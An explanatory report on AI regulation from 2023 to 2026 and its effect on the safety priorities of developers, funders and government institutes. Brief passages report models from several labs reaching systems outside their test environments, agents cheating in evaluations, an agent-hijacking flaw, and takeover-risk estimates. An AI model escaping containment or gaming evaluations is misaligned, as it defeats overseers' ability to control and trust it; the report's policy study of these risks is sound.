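# How the AI regulation events of 2023–2025 affected the safety priorities of AI developers and funders

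## The events, the organisations, and how to tell whether one moved the other

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accidents, or people losing control of the systems they build. For most of the field's history, researchers and a few donors sustained this work with little government involvement. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, officials in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento began to write rules for the companies that train the most capable models. In 2025 a new US administration withdrew much of the federal effort, while the European Union and some American states continued theirs.

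Many decisions about how to spend money and time on AI safety depended on guesses about which rules would exist a few years later. For example, a set of tests for dangerous abilities is worth more if the law requires companies to run it. So when expectations about the law changed, spending should have changed too. It is hard to tell whether it did, because AI was changing fast over the same two years, and so were the fortunes of the people who fund safety work.

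### What governments did, October 2023 to December 2025

- 30 October 2023: US President Joe Biden signs an order on safe and trustworthy AI, which the Federal Register prints as *Executive Order 14110* (2023).
- 1 August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force, the first date in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.
- 29 August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI agree to let a US government institute test their new models, as the standards agency NIST announces in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.
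- 29 September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), rejects a state bill on catastrophic AI risks.
- 5 November 2024: Donald Trump wins the US presidential election.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order on taking office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs a replacement order, in the Federal Register (2025), that makes American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy.
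- 3 June 2025: The US AI Safety Institute gets a new name and brief in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).
- 1 July 2025: Senators drop a ban on state AI rules from a tax bill, as Bloomberg Government reports in *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).
- 10 July 2025: Independent experts deliver the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).
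- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, one of several federal moves that the law firm Mayer Brown lists in *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025).
- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs a narrower AI safety law, which the Office of the Governor of California describes in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).
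- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an order against state AI laws, in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- 19 December 2025: New York gets a safety law for advanced models, the RAISE Act, as told in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

The federal government mostly retreated from regulating AI, though not consistently. The proposed ban on state AI rules would have lasted ten years, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. White House advisers supported it, but almost every Republican senator voted to drop it. In December, Trump issued an executive order with the same aim, known as preemption (overriding state laws with federal law or policy). The order relies on lawsuits against states and conditions on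 federal funding, and it also proposes a national framework, according to the policy database AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

Accurate expectations about regulation therefore differed by jurisdiction, and did not simply rise in 2023 and fall in 2025. In July 2025, a compliance lawyer at an AI company had a new European rulebook to read, while a think tank in Washington was waiting for an action plan from an administration hostile to regulation.

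### Who pays for what

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind matter most here. They employ many of the field's researchers and publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how a company will test its models for severe risks and what safeguards it will then apply.

Philanthropic funders pay for much of the safety work outside the companies. The largest is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Smaller funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype.

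The British and American governments set up their AI safety institutes late, in the months around Biden's order. The institutes test models and write guidance, but neither can stop a company from releasing a model. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

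Advocacy groups try to get particular rules adopted. On the day of the California veto, three of them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, issued a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Companies also lobby, usually with more people. Bloomberg Government called the ban on state rules the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry, according to figures from the watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory cited in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA.

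The work comes in four kinds. Technical safety research tries to make AI systems reliable, well-behaved and hard to misuse. Governance research studies the laws, standards and institutions that could manage the risks. Advocacy tries to persuade lawmakers or the public. Compliance work is the testing, documentation and reporting that a company does to meet a legal duty. An organisation's allocation is how it divides its money, staff time and computing power among these four.

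The distinction between research and advocacy groups is unclear, which affects the statistics. The essay from CeSIA's head gives a ratio of roughly 3.6 researchers to every advocate in US AI governance, and treats that as far too few advocates. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a hostile critique, counts several groups that also publish research, such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Palisade Research, as "lobbyists and activists". Under that definition, the ratio would look quite different. Any claim that money moved "from research to advocacy" therefore depends on how the grants were classified.

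### Why a forecast about law should move money

Take an invented example. A funder can pay for one of two research projects. Project A develops tests that companies will run only if rules require them. It is worth 10 units of safety if strong regulation arrives and 1 unit if regulation stays weak. Project B develops a technique that companies would adopt on their own, say because it also makes their products more reliable. It is worth 5 units under strong regulation and 4 under weak. Write p for the chance of strong regulation:

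value of A = 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p

value of B = 5p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + p

| Chance of strong regulation | Project A | Project B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.2 | 4.8 | A |
| 50% | 5.5 | 4.5 | A |
| 37.5% | 4.375 | 4.375 | tie |
| 20% | 2.8 | 4.2 | B |

The projects are the same in each row, and only the funder's estimate changes in response to the news. That change should affect the funder's choice only if the estimate crosses 37.5%. A funder whose estimate falls from 80% to 50% has lost a lot of confidence but should still pay for A, while a funder whose estimate falls from 40% to 35% should switch. An unchanged allocation is therefore poor evidence that nobody changed their mind.

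Real funders rarely switch everything at once, because the first grants in an area tend to fund the best work. Suppose the value of each project grows with the square root of its funding, which is again an invented assumption but a common way to model diminishing returns. The best split then gives A about 60% of the budget at a 50% chance and about 31% at a 20% chance. So even a large change in expectations should shift the emphasis of funding, and type A projects should still be funded.

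Something like this reasoning did shape the field. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts by a researcher who helped write the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, reconstructs the plan that the researcher and their colleagues followed in 2024. Part of the plan was to "buy time" through companies' conditional promises and government red lines. That was the main reason to push talented people into evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. Evaluations could build political will, and nobody could enforce a conditional promise without them. They were largely a type A project. The plan also included techniques for aligning or controlling current models, which are closer to type B. One reader objected that this was the plan of a single circle around the Berkeley research centre Constellation, which seems fair, since other people in the field had other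 plans.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, sorts strategies against misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their makers did not intend) by how much political will each one needs in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). With strong international cooperation, researchers might get ten years for safety work. If only the US government acts, they get one to three years. A leading company acting alone might use a lead of two to nine months for this work. In the scenario with minimal support, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. A research project that needs five years makes sense in the first scenario but is close to useless in the last.

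People also disagree about how far a single event should move the estimate. In *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*, a discussion among safety researchers, one participant doubts that early rules would tighten quickly, arguing that regulators take decades, and sometimes need a disaster or two, to get from requiring paperwork to making something effectively illegal. Anyone who holds that view should have raised the estimate only a little in 2023, and so would have had a smaller increase to reverse in 2025.

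### Advocacy follows a different rule

Projects A and B take the chance of regulation, p, as given. Advocacy is meant to change p, so its value is the change it causes in p multiplied by how much better strong regulation is than weak regulation.

To continue the invented example, suppose strong regulation is worth 100 units more than weak regulation and has a 50% chance of passing. A campaign that costs the same as project A could raise that chance to 54%. That gain is worth 4 units, so the funder does better with A, which is worth 5.5. If the chance then falls to 20%, the right response depends on how much a campaign can still affect it. If lawmakers have stopped listening, the same campaign might raise the chance only to 21%, which is worth 1 unit, and the funder should not pay for it. But if a ban on state laws is heading for a vote, and the chance would fall to 12% without a campaign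 against the ban, preventing that drop is worth 8 units. That is almost twice project B's 4.2, so the campaign is worth paying for.

This is why a rise in advocacy spending after Trump's election does not by itself show whether a funder had become more or less hopeful. The three Californian groups called the 2024 veto a setback and promised further work on legislation, which is consistent with despairing of SB 1047 while being optimistic about the next bill.

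The head of CeSIA argues for more advocacy in these terms. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes one main criticism of Greenblatt's scheme, which is that it treats political will as fixed when people can work to raise it. According to the essay, Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% with minimal support and about 7% under strong international agreement, though he has since narrowed the gap. If the real gap is close to that size, even a small shift in p is very valuable.

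Opponents dispute both factors in the multiplication, the shift in p and the value of success. Advocacy can backfire by making AI a partisan issue or locking in bad rules, which would make the shift or its value negative. The essay answers that AI policy is already partisan and the rules already flawed, but this is a weak answer because a partisan issue can become more partisan. Its better argument is that the disagreement with sceptics such as the policy analyst Dean Ball is mostly about how likely catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk near 50% will accept a high chance of clumsy law. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* disputes the value of success. It argues that campaigners have never explained how slowing AI development would make it more careful, and if it would not, changing p achieves nothing.

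### How to test whether regulation caused a change

A company may loosen a policy, or a funder may redirect money, a few months after a political event. To check whether the event influenced the decision, it helps to look at the timing, the reasons people gave, the size of the change, rival explanations, and what would probably have happened without the event.

Timing is the easiest thing to check but also the easiest to get wrong, because the date that matters is when people came to expect the change. In the second part of *Have we already lost?*, the author recalls concluding on election night in November 2024 that AI governance had moved to "hard mode", eleven weeks before Trump revoked anything. A grant decision from December 2024 could therefore be a response to a revocation that had not yet happened. The AI Act is a stronger example because its dates were public long in advance. A developer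 that hired compliance staff in early 2025 may well have been reacting to a duty that began in August. Timing can still rule out an event as the cause if the planning started before anyone expected that event.

Judging whether an event changed an organisation's priorities requires comparing the size of the event with the size of the change. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 actions in Biden's order, but the order assigned them to over 50 federal bodies, so the count doesn't show how much its revocation changed developers' duties. Similarly, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, attacked "censorship and regulations" when he announced the renaming of the US institute, but the U.S. Department of Commerce kept voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks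 among the institute's tasks. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie interpreted the change as the old mission under a new name. If a funder abandoned a whole research area after the renaming, there was probably another cause.

On the money side, shares and totals can point in opposite directions. A funder that raises advocacy grants from $10 million to $15 million while its whole budget doubles from $100 million to $200 million has given advocates more money and a smaller share, 7.5% instead of 10%. (These figures are invented too.)

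The rival explanations are the hardest part, since they all arrived together. The author of *Have we already lost?* gives several reasons for losing faith in the 2024 plan, and the US administration is only one of them. Companies' voluntary commitments turned out weaker than the author had hoped. AI progress was fast enough that near-full automation of coding by 2028 had become a live possibility. Ambitious research programmes had mostly not paid off. And Anthropic had come to employ, in the author's estimate, more than half of the field's talent weighted by skill, though one commenter thought the claim that the field had no independent life outside Anthropic was an exaggeration. An organisation that changed course in 2025 could have done so for any of these reasons or all of them. They do not predict quite the same things, however:

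| Explanation | What should follow if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Weaker expected US regulation | Work that depends on federal rules shrinks; work aimed at Europe or the states holds up or grows |
| Faster AI progress | Projects that pay off within a year or two gain everywhere, whatever the local law |
| Competition between developers | Companies loosen the promises that their rivals never made |
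| Hiring limits | Money sits unspent, or goes to areas where qualified people are available |
| Richer donors | Every kind of work grows, and the shares barely move |

These patterns overlap. Competition and weak regulation are especially hard to distinguish, because a binding rule on every company would remove much of the competitive pressure to cut corners. When a developer blames its rivals, the underlying problem may be the lack of such a rule.

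The question of what would have happened anyway matters most for compliance work. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but Anthropic had already published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two years before Newsom signed the law. For Anthropic, the effect of the requirement is whatever the company now does beyond its earlier practice, plus anything it would have dropped without the law. What it would have dropped can't be seen unless a competitor outside the law's reach drops the same thing. It helps to compare companies that already had a framework with those that did not, or the years before a law with the years after.

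The reasons people give are the most direct evidence available, but they are weak on their own because organisations choose public reasons to suit an audience. The head of CeSIA reports that almost all the think tanks whose members speak freely with him about extinction risk obscure the subject in public. His main example is a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society groups. Most of them had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, but their submission named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA itself removed the page about risks from its website for similar reasons, which he now regrets. He admits that his organisation would gain from more advocacy funding, but his account of its evasions does not flatter him.

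Developers and funders have similar motives. A company that wants to relax a burdensome promise has a strong reason to blame governments for failing to act, whether or not that failure drove its decision. A funder wary of political attack may describe a retreat from advocacy as a judgement about research quality. Their explanations deserve more weight when they wrote them down before the decision, or when the explanation goes against their interests. *Have we already lost?*, for example, attributes the failure of the 2024 policy plans partly to its author's own naivety.

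## The US executive order, its revocation, and the government safety institutes

Biden's October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and mostly instructs federal agencies. The short part that bound AI companies used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make developers of "dual-use foundation models" report to the Commerce Department. These were large general-purpose models that could seriously help someone build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, or that could escape human control through deception.

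Developers had to report their current and planned training runs, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until the department settled on a better definition, the requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the model learned mainly from biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second had to report those too. A cluster of that speed would reach the general threshold in about eleven and a half days at its theoretical peak, and in perhaps a month at the efficiency of real training runs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the strongest public model when Biden signed the order, took about a fifth of the computing operations set as the general threshold.

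The order required companies to report test results but not to run any tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. After that, they were to report how their models performed in tests based on the guidance.

### What was in force on 20 January 2025

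The reporting duty was already in effect by the end of January 2024, when the Biden administration announced that the Commerce Department was using its powers to demand the reports. In September the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when Trump took office.

The order gave NIST 270 days to complete its tasks. On the final day, 26 July 2024, NIST released guidance on the risks of generative AI and on secure software development. It also released a draft of its guidance on preventing the misuse of dual-use models, followed by a second draft in January 2025. This guidance might have given companies a common standard for their safety tests, but it was still unfinished when the order was revoked.

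According to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, the revocation was item (ggg) in another order, making it the 59th of the Biden measures that Trump cancelled that day. The replacement order three days later did not require developers to report anything. It directed officials to write an action plan and, according to the Federal Register text, to review everything that agencies had done under the old order, so finished guidance did not disappear automatically.

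| Part of the federal effort | Position on 20 January 2025 | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports on training runs and tests | In force for about a year | The duty ended |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Still a proposal | Lost the order behind it |
| NIST guidance on generative AI | In use, and voluntary | Stayed available, subject to review |
| NIST guidance on misuse of dual-use models | Second draft | Lost its deadline and its link to company reports |
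| US AI Safety Institute and its testing agreements | Running | Continued |

### The institute that outlived the order

The Commerce Department announced an AI safety institute inside NIST two days after Biden signed the order, largely to carry out the tasks the order had given NIST. The order itself never mentions such an institute, so its revocation did not abolish the institute but left it with much less to do.

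The American institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered major new models before and after release, similarly survived because they were voluntary. In autumn 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. The work continued under Trump. In September 2025, eight months after the revocation, OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who also used a technique to hijack the agent could have exploited the flaws about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within a business day.

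This is fairly strong evidence that revoking the order did not stop government testing. It is weaker evidence about what kind of testing continued, since any software company would accept any government's help in finding security holes in its product.

The June 2025 renaming changed the institute's stated purpose more than the revocation had. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre's name changed again, from CAISI to CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six duties, worded almost exactly as they were in 2025. One is the voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks that the 2025 renaming had left in place. Three are largely about foreign competition: assessing rival countries' systems, looking for hidden behaviour in them,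 and guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

Biden's order had named the evasion of human control as a danger alongside weapons and cyberattacks. It is missing from the centre's list of risks and from the five focus areas in a March presentation from NIST (2026), which range from the spread of AI through the American economy to competition with China. But the centre's list only gives examples, and its research blog has a post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, a problem close to loss of control. A researcher at the centre could probably still study loss of control, but it would be harder to describe the work as a priority.

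### Ten million dollars a year

Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in fiscal 2024. Two years later, under a new administration, the amount had barely changed. In a letter asking for more money, House members (2026) put it at $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's AI work. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $11.0 million, and IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million. These figures may cover slightly different things, but by any of them the centre is tiny compared with the companies it tests.

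The administration then requested $28.0 million for the centre in its fiscal 2027 budget, an increase, while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programmes overall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Gates and Szakal list the purposes as testing commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analysing Chinese models, and promoting America's "technological and marketplace dominance". FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, had already told Congress in January 2026 that the centre could use more resources. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who questioned him, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

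The American effort looks much worse judged by the centre's leadership and publications than by its budget, which suggested that little happened in 2025 and that growth was on the way in 2026. In March 2026 the centre was recruiting, and *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) described its work as expanding. In April it got a new director and lost him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (PYMNTS, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, 2026). On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent the White House a letter about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its test findings on frontier models.

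By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics will now shape the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. Both could be true, but outsiders can't check the findings while the centre isn't publishing them.

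### Testing before release comes back, without the duty

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that revived part of what he had cancelled. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a secret benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order bars using this process as a basis for compulsory licensing.

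This is a better design than Biden's in one respect, because testing what a model can do is a more direct guide to danger than measuring computing power. But a government can only test a model that already exists, whereas it can set a computing threshold before training begins. The new process also covers only cyber abilities and is voluntary for companies. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) links the order to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which had exposed serious software vulnerabilities, and reports that Trump had cancelled another version more than a week earlier.

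The June order also reduced NIST's role. Under Biden, NIST was to write the testing guidance, but now the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA run the process, and NIST is only consulted. Within weeks of the order, there were reports that the centre had to stop publishing. The timing suggests a connection, since the administration had just chosen to classify its most sensitive evaluations, but neither the order's text nor the budget request calls for withholding everything else.

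On 29 September the heads or senior executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a two-page accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on each model during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. Six weeks later the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

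The accord asks for more than Biden's order did, at least on paper, because it covers testing as well as reports. It resulted from a run of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached systems outside their test environments. The White House went further in response to events in AI development in 2026 than it had in response to the arguments of 2023, though it still preferred voluntary commitments to binding rules.

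### Britain kept the money and changed the sign on the door

The British institute began with far more money than its American counterpart. In April 2023, six months before Biden's order, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models, which became the AI Safety Institute in November. The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year.

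When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised that its work would not change, and it mostly did not. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office on matters such as fraud and child abuse images, and the government made clear that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. Chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks remained its main concerns, and it kept its teams working on alignment and on keeping control of AI systems.

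The institute's grants are the best evidence of its priorities, and they suggest that it did not retreat from the older safety concerns when it dropped "safety" from its name. In May 2024, before the renaming, it announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic" safety, meaning how society can withstand the effects of AI. A £5 million fund for work on safeguards and related problems followed in March 2025, after the renaming. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, the institute launched its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, with £15 million for research on AI systems that might act against their makers' intentions. That fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026.

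Another British agency, ARIA, which funds high-risk research, has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. It aims to combine AI systems with mathematical models of the world and proofs that the systems' actions stay within safe limits. The programme is a bet on one ambitious technical idea, and its value depends little on legislation. It is closer to project B than to project A in the previous section's invented example.

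### Did government money overtake philanthropy?

A hand-built dataset of grants and events in the field supports the claim that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. Its main government entries are $159 million for the British institute, $74 million for ARIA, $36.5 million for Canada, $20 million for the US National Science Foundation and $19.7 million for Australia. These total about $309 million, three-quarters of it from the two British entries, the institute and ARIA.

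The claim holds for the total funding that governments announced, but it is much less certain as a claim about who pays independent researchers. The British institute spends much of its money on its own staff and computing, and university groups cannot apply for that share. Governments also tend to announce several years of spending at once, which makes funding in 2023 look larger than it was. The dataset counts individual grants but leaves out donors' annual totals, so it can include a whole government programme and miss part of a foundation's giving.

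The three British grant schemes and ARIA's programme offered outside applicants a total of roughly £100 million, spread over several years. That is a large new source, but it does not clearly exceed what the big foundations gave over the same period. Private funders also contributed to government programmes. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the National Science Foundation's $20 million programme. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business backed the Alignment Project from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later.

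The US order did not cause the change, whichever way one counts. Britain announced its £100 million before Biden signed the order, and the revocation took away little research money because the US government had never provided much. In early 2025, a funder could therefore learn more about whether public money for safety research was drying up by looking at Britain than at the US.

### Did anyone drop the work, or take it over?

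No developer is known to have stopped a line of safety testing because the order ended. There was little reason to expect this, since the order had only required developers to submit reports, the largest developers already tested their models under their own policies, and the agreements with the institute continued. But it would be hard to tell if a company had run fewer tests after January 2025, because the reports were never public.

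From January 2025 until at least the June 2026 order, American developers had no general federal duty to tell the government about their largest training runs or their test results. This was a loss for the federal government, which could learn only what companies chose to share. The loss was smaller for outside researchers, who had never seen the reports.

Others have taken over some of the public evaluation work, mostly since the centre went quiet in 2026. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). In July NIST itself opened a separate platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). The accord's call for outside auditors should create more such work, and companies will presumably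 pay for it.

That arrangement worries people who want independent results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they pick. This is an overstatement, given the British institute's tests. But the complaint would have been nearly as fair in 2024, when Biden's order was in force, because companies were sending the government results from tests they had designed themselves.

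## California's vetoed bill SB 1047 and the narrower laws that followed

Biden's order let companies choose which safety tests to run. SB 1047, a California bill, would have required them to test their most expensive models before release and hire outside auditors to check their work every year. The legislature passed it in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. By Newsom's count, California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so the bill would have had nearly the effect of a national law.

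### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million. It also applied when someone spent more than $10 million on a large amount of further training for such a model. It did not cover start-ups or university laboratories with ordinary budgets.

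The bill targeted "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included crimes on the same scale committed by a model with little human oversight.

Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and publish a safety and security protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records that would let someone else repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the company could not have released the model or used it in its own operations.

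The legal standard was "reasonable care". To judge whether a developer had met it, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how thoroughly it had investigated the risks, and how its precautions compared with those of its rivals. The comparison with rivals could have mattered a lot, since a company with a visibly weaker protocol would have been easier to sue.

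The state's attorney general could have sought damages and court orders. A violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, could also have brought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. The maximum fines for first and later violations would have been $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest model the bill covered, and $100 million and $300 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train.

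SB 1047 would have required companies selling large amounts of computing power to identify customers who bought enough to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations, including updates to the computing threshold. Developers would also have had to consider the US AI Safety Institute's voluntary guidance, which would have given it some legal weight.

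The audits were to begin in January 2026. In the summer of 2024, groups that built safety tests or trained auditors therefore knew when they might start getting customers because of the law, but the veto removed that date.

### Supporters, opponents and the governor's reasons

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, backed the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, told reporters that governments usually wait for a technology to do harm and then regret it, and these supporters made the same argument. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its June analysis with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of risks as severe as human extinction. By then the state Senate had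 passed the bill 32 to 1.

Business groups opposed SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as the global centre of AI (CalChamber, 2024). OpenAI also opposed it, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without fully endorsing it.

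In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was put to a risky use, so a large system performing a basic task would face the same strict rules as one making critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems do.

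TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported Wiener's reply that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Wiener had a point, because if the main problem was that dangerous small models escaped the rules, the remedy was a broader bill. The law that Newsom signed a year later kept the 10²⁶ threshold and reserved its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It addressed neither of Newsom's two main complaints about scope, but it placed a far lighter burden on the companies than SB 1047 would have.

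Newsom also cited the US AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks, as an example of the evidence-based work he preferred. Trump revoked the executive order behind that guidance less than four months later.

### The bills clause by clause

California's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that lawmakers rewrite it, and she signed the rewritten version in March 2026. The comparison below draws on the bill texts, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), and the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

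| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million | Developers that spent over $5 million on one frontier model and $100 million in total | As SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Written before training, with tests, safeguards and shutdown conditions | Published framework, which the company writes and must follow | Published protocol covering tests, protections and cybersecurity | As SB 53 |
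| Release of risky models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; attorney general can seek damages | Fines for breaking the disclosure rules or the company's own framework | Fines for breaking the act's duties | As SB 53, with no right for individuals to sue under the act |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Every year | None |
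| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on severe risks | Employees and contractors | No section of their own |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

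The biggest change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is in the developer's duty. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, and courts would have decided whether they had. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The law sets no minimum standard for the framework's contents, a point made explicitly in the committee's analysis. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

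This gives companies a reason to promise less, because vague promises are harder to break. Anthropic made the opposite argument in its letter supporting SB 53, warning that without the law, competition could tempt developers to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes. Both effects are plausible. Under the law, a large developer would find it hard to abandon its framework but much easier to weaken it.

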